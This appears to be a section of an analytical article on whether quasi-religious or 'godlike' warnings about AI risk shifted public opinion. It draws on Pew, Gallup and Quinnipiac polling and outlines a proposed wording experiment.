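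Engagious gives no figures and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants then mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but the script's reference to science fiction had more or less prompted this. Engagious doesn't report anyone mentioning God.

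### Testing the word "godlike"

None of these studies isolates the effect of godlike wording. Hoes and Gilardi compared topics, Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes, and Engagious changed the evidence and the people giving the warning. Comparing one forecast with and without the word "godlike" would come closer. But the word also implies enormous power, so if readers became more frightened, it would be unclear whether they were reacting to the religious association or to the power.

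*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people for their views on AI before and after they read articles that described an AI system in either human-like or plain language. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers, to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

An experiment on godlike wording could use four versions of an article about ASI, all with the same facts, dates and evidence. The first would describe the system plainly, as better than the best experts. The second would call it "immensely powerful", the third would call it "godlike", and the fourth would say that it would bring "the apocalypse". Readers would then say how likely they thought such a system was, whether engineers could switch it off, what government should do and how much they trusted the writer.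 Comparing responses to "immensely powerful" and "godlike" would show what the religious word adds. Researchers would also need enough religious and non-religious readers to compare the two groups, since they might react differently to the same word.

The experiment would have to be large because one word probably has a small effect. It would need about 1,600 readers for each version, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions. That is a third more readers than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their largest study, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

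### Whether religious-sounding warnings caused a backlash

Amodei blames a backlash on people who warned about AI in quasi-religious terms in 2023 and 2024. If the public had turned against such warnings, concern about AI should have fallen afterwards. Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures below come from the Pew Research Center (2026).

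| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the months when the warnings became prominent and has stayed at about that level. The fall of two points between 2023 and 2025 is small enough to be chance. Millions of people also first used ChatGPT in the months when concern rose, so the warnings may not have caused the rise.

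Other polls show more movement. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it remained higher than in 2023 and 2024. The earlier improvement could reflect a mild backlash against the warnings, or people getting used to AI.

However, familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people view it more favorably. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That share had already reached 53% by September 2025.

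Questions about extinction and loss of control are closer to what Amodei had in mind. In May 2023, leading researchers and chief executives, including Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Opponents most often objected that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more. Trippenbach and colleagues found that around 60% of people were still concerned about losing control of AI in 2025, in polls with various wordings. The statement was soberly worded, so the poll about it can't show how people would have reacted to a more religious version.

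The public therefore doesn't seem to have turned against warnings about AI, though concern might have risen further if the warnings had been calmer. Amodei also complained that politicians had come to care more about AI's opportunities than its risks. Opinion polls can't test that claim. Politicians can ignore a worry that voters rank low, and people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when Trippenbach's foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025.

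Amodei also expected the issue to become polarised. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the speed of AI development fits that prediction, but it may partly reflect which party holds the White House. The AI Policy Institute found a one-point gap on whether companies should wait until they can control AI smarter than humans.

People may also reject a warning because of who gives it. The warnings that failed to convince conservatives in July came from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and in Quinnipiac's September poll 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI that promised a kind of salvation, but participants did not believe many of its "miraculous claims" about health, long life, food and the economy.
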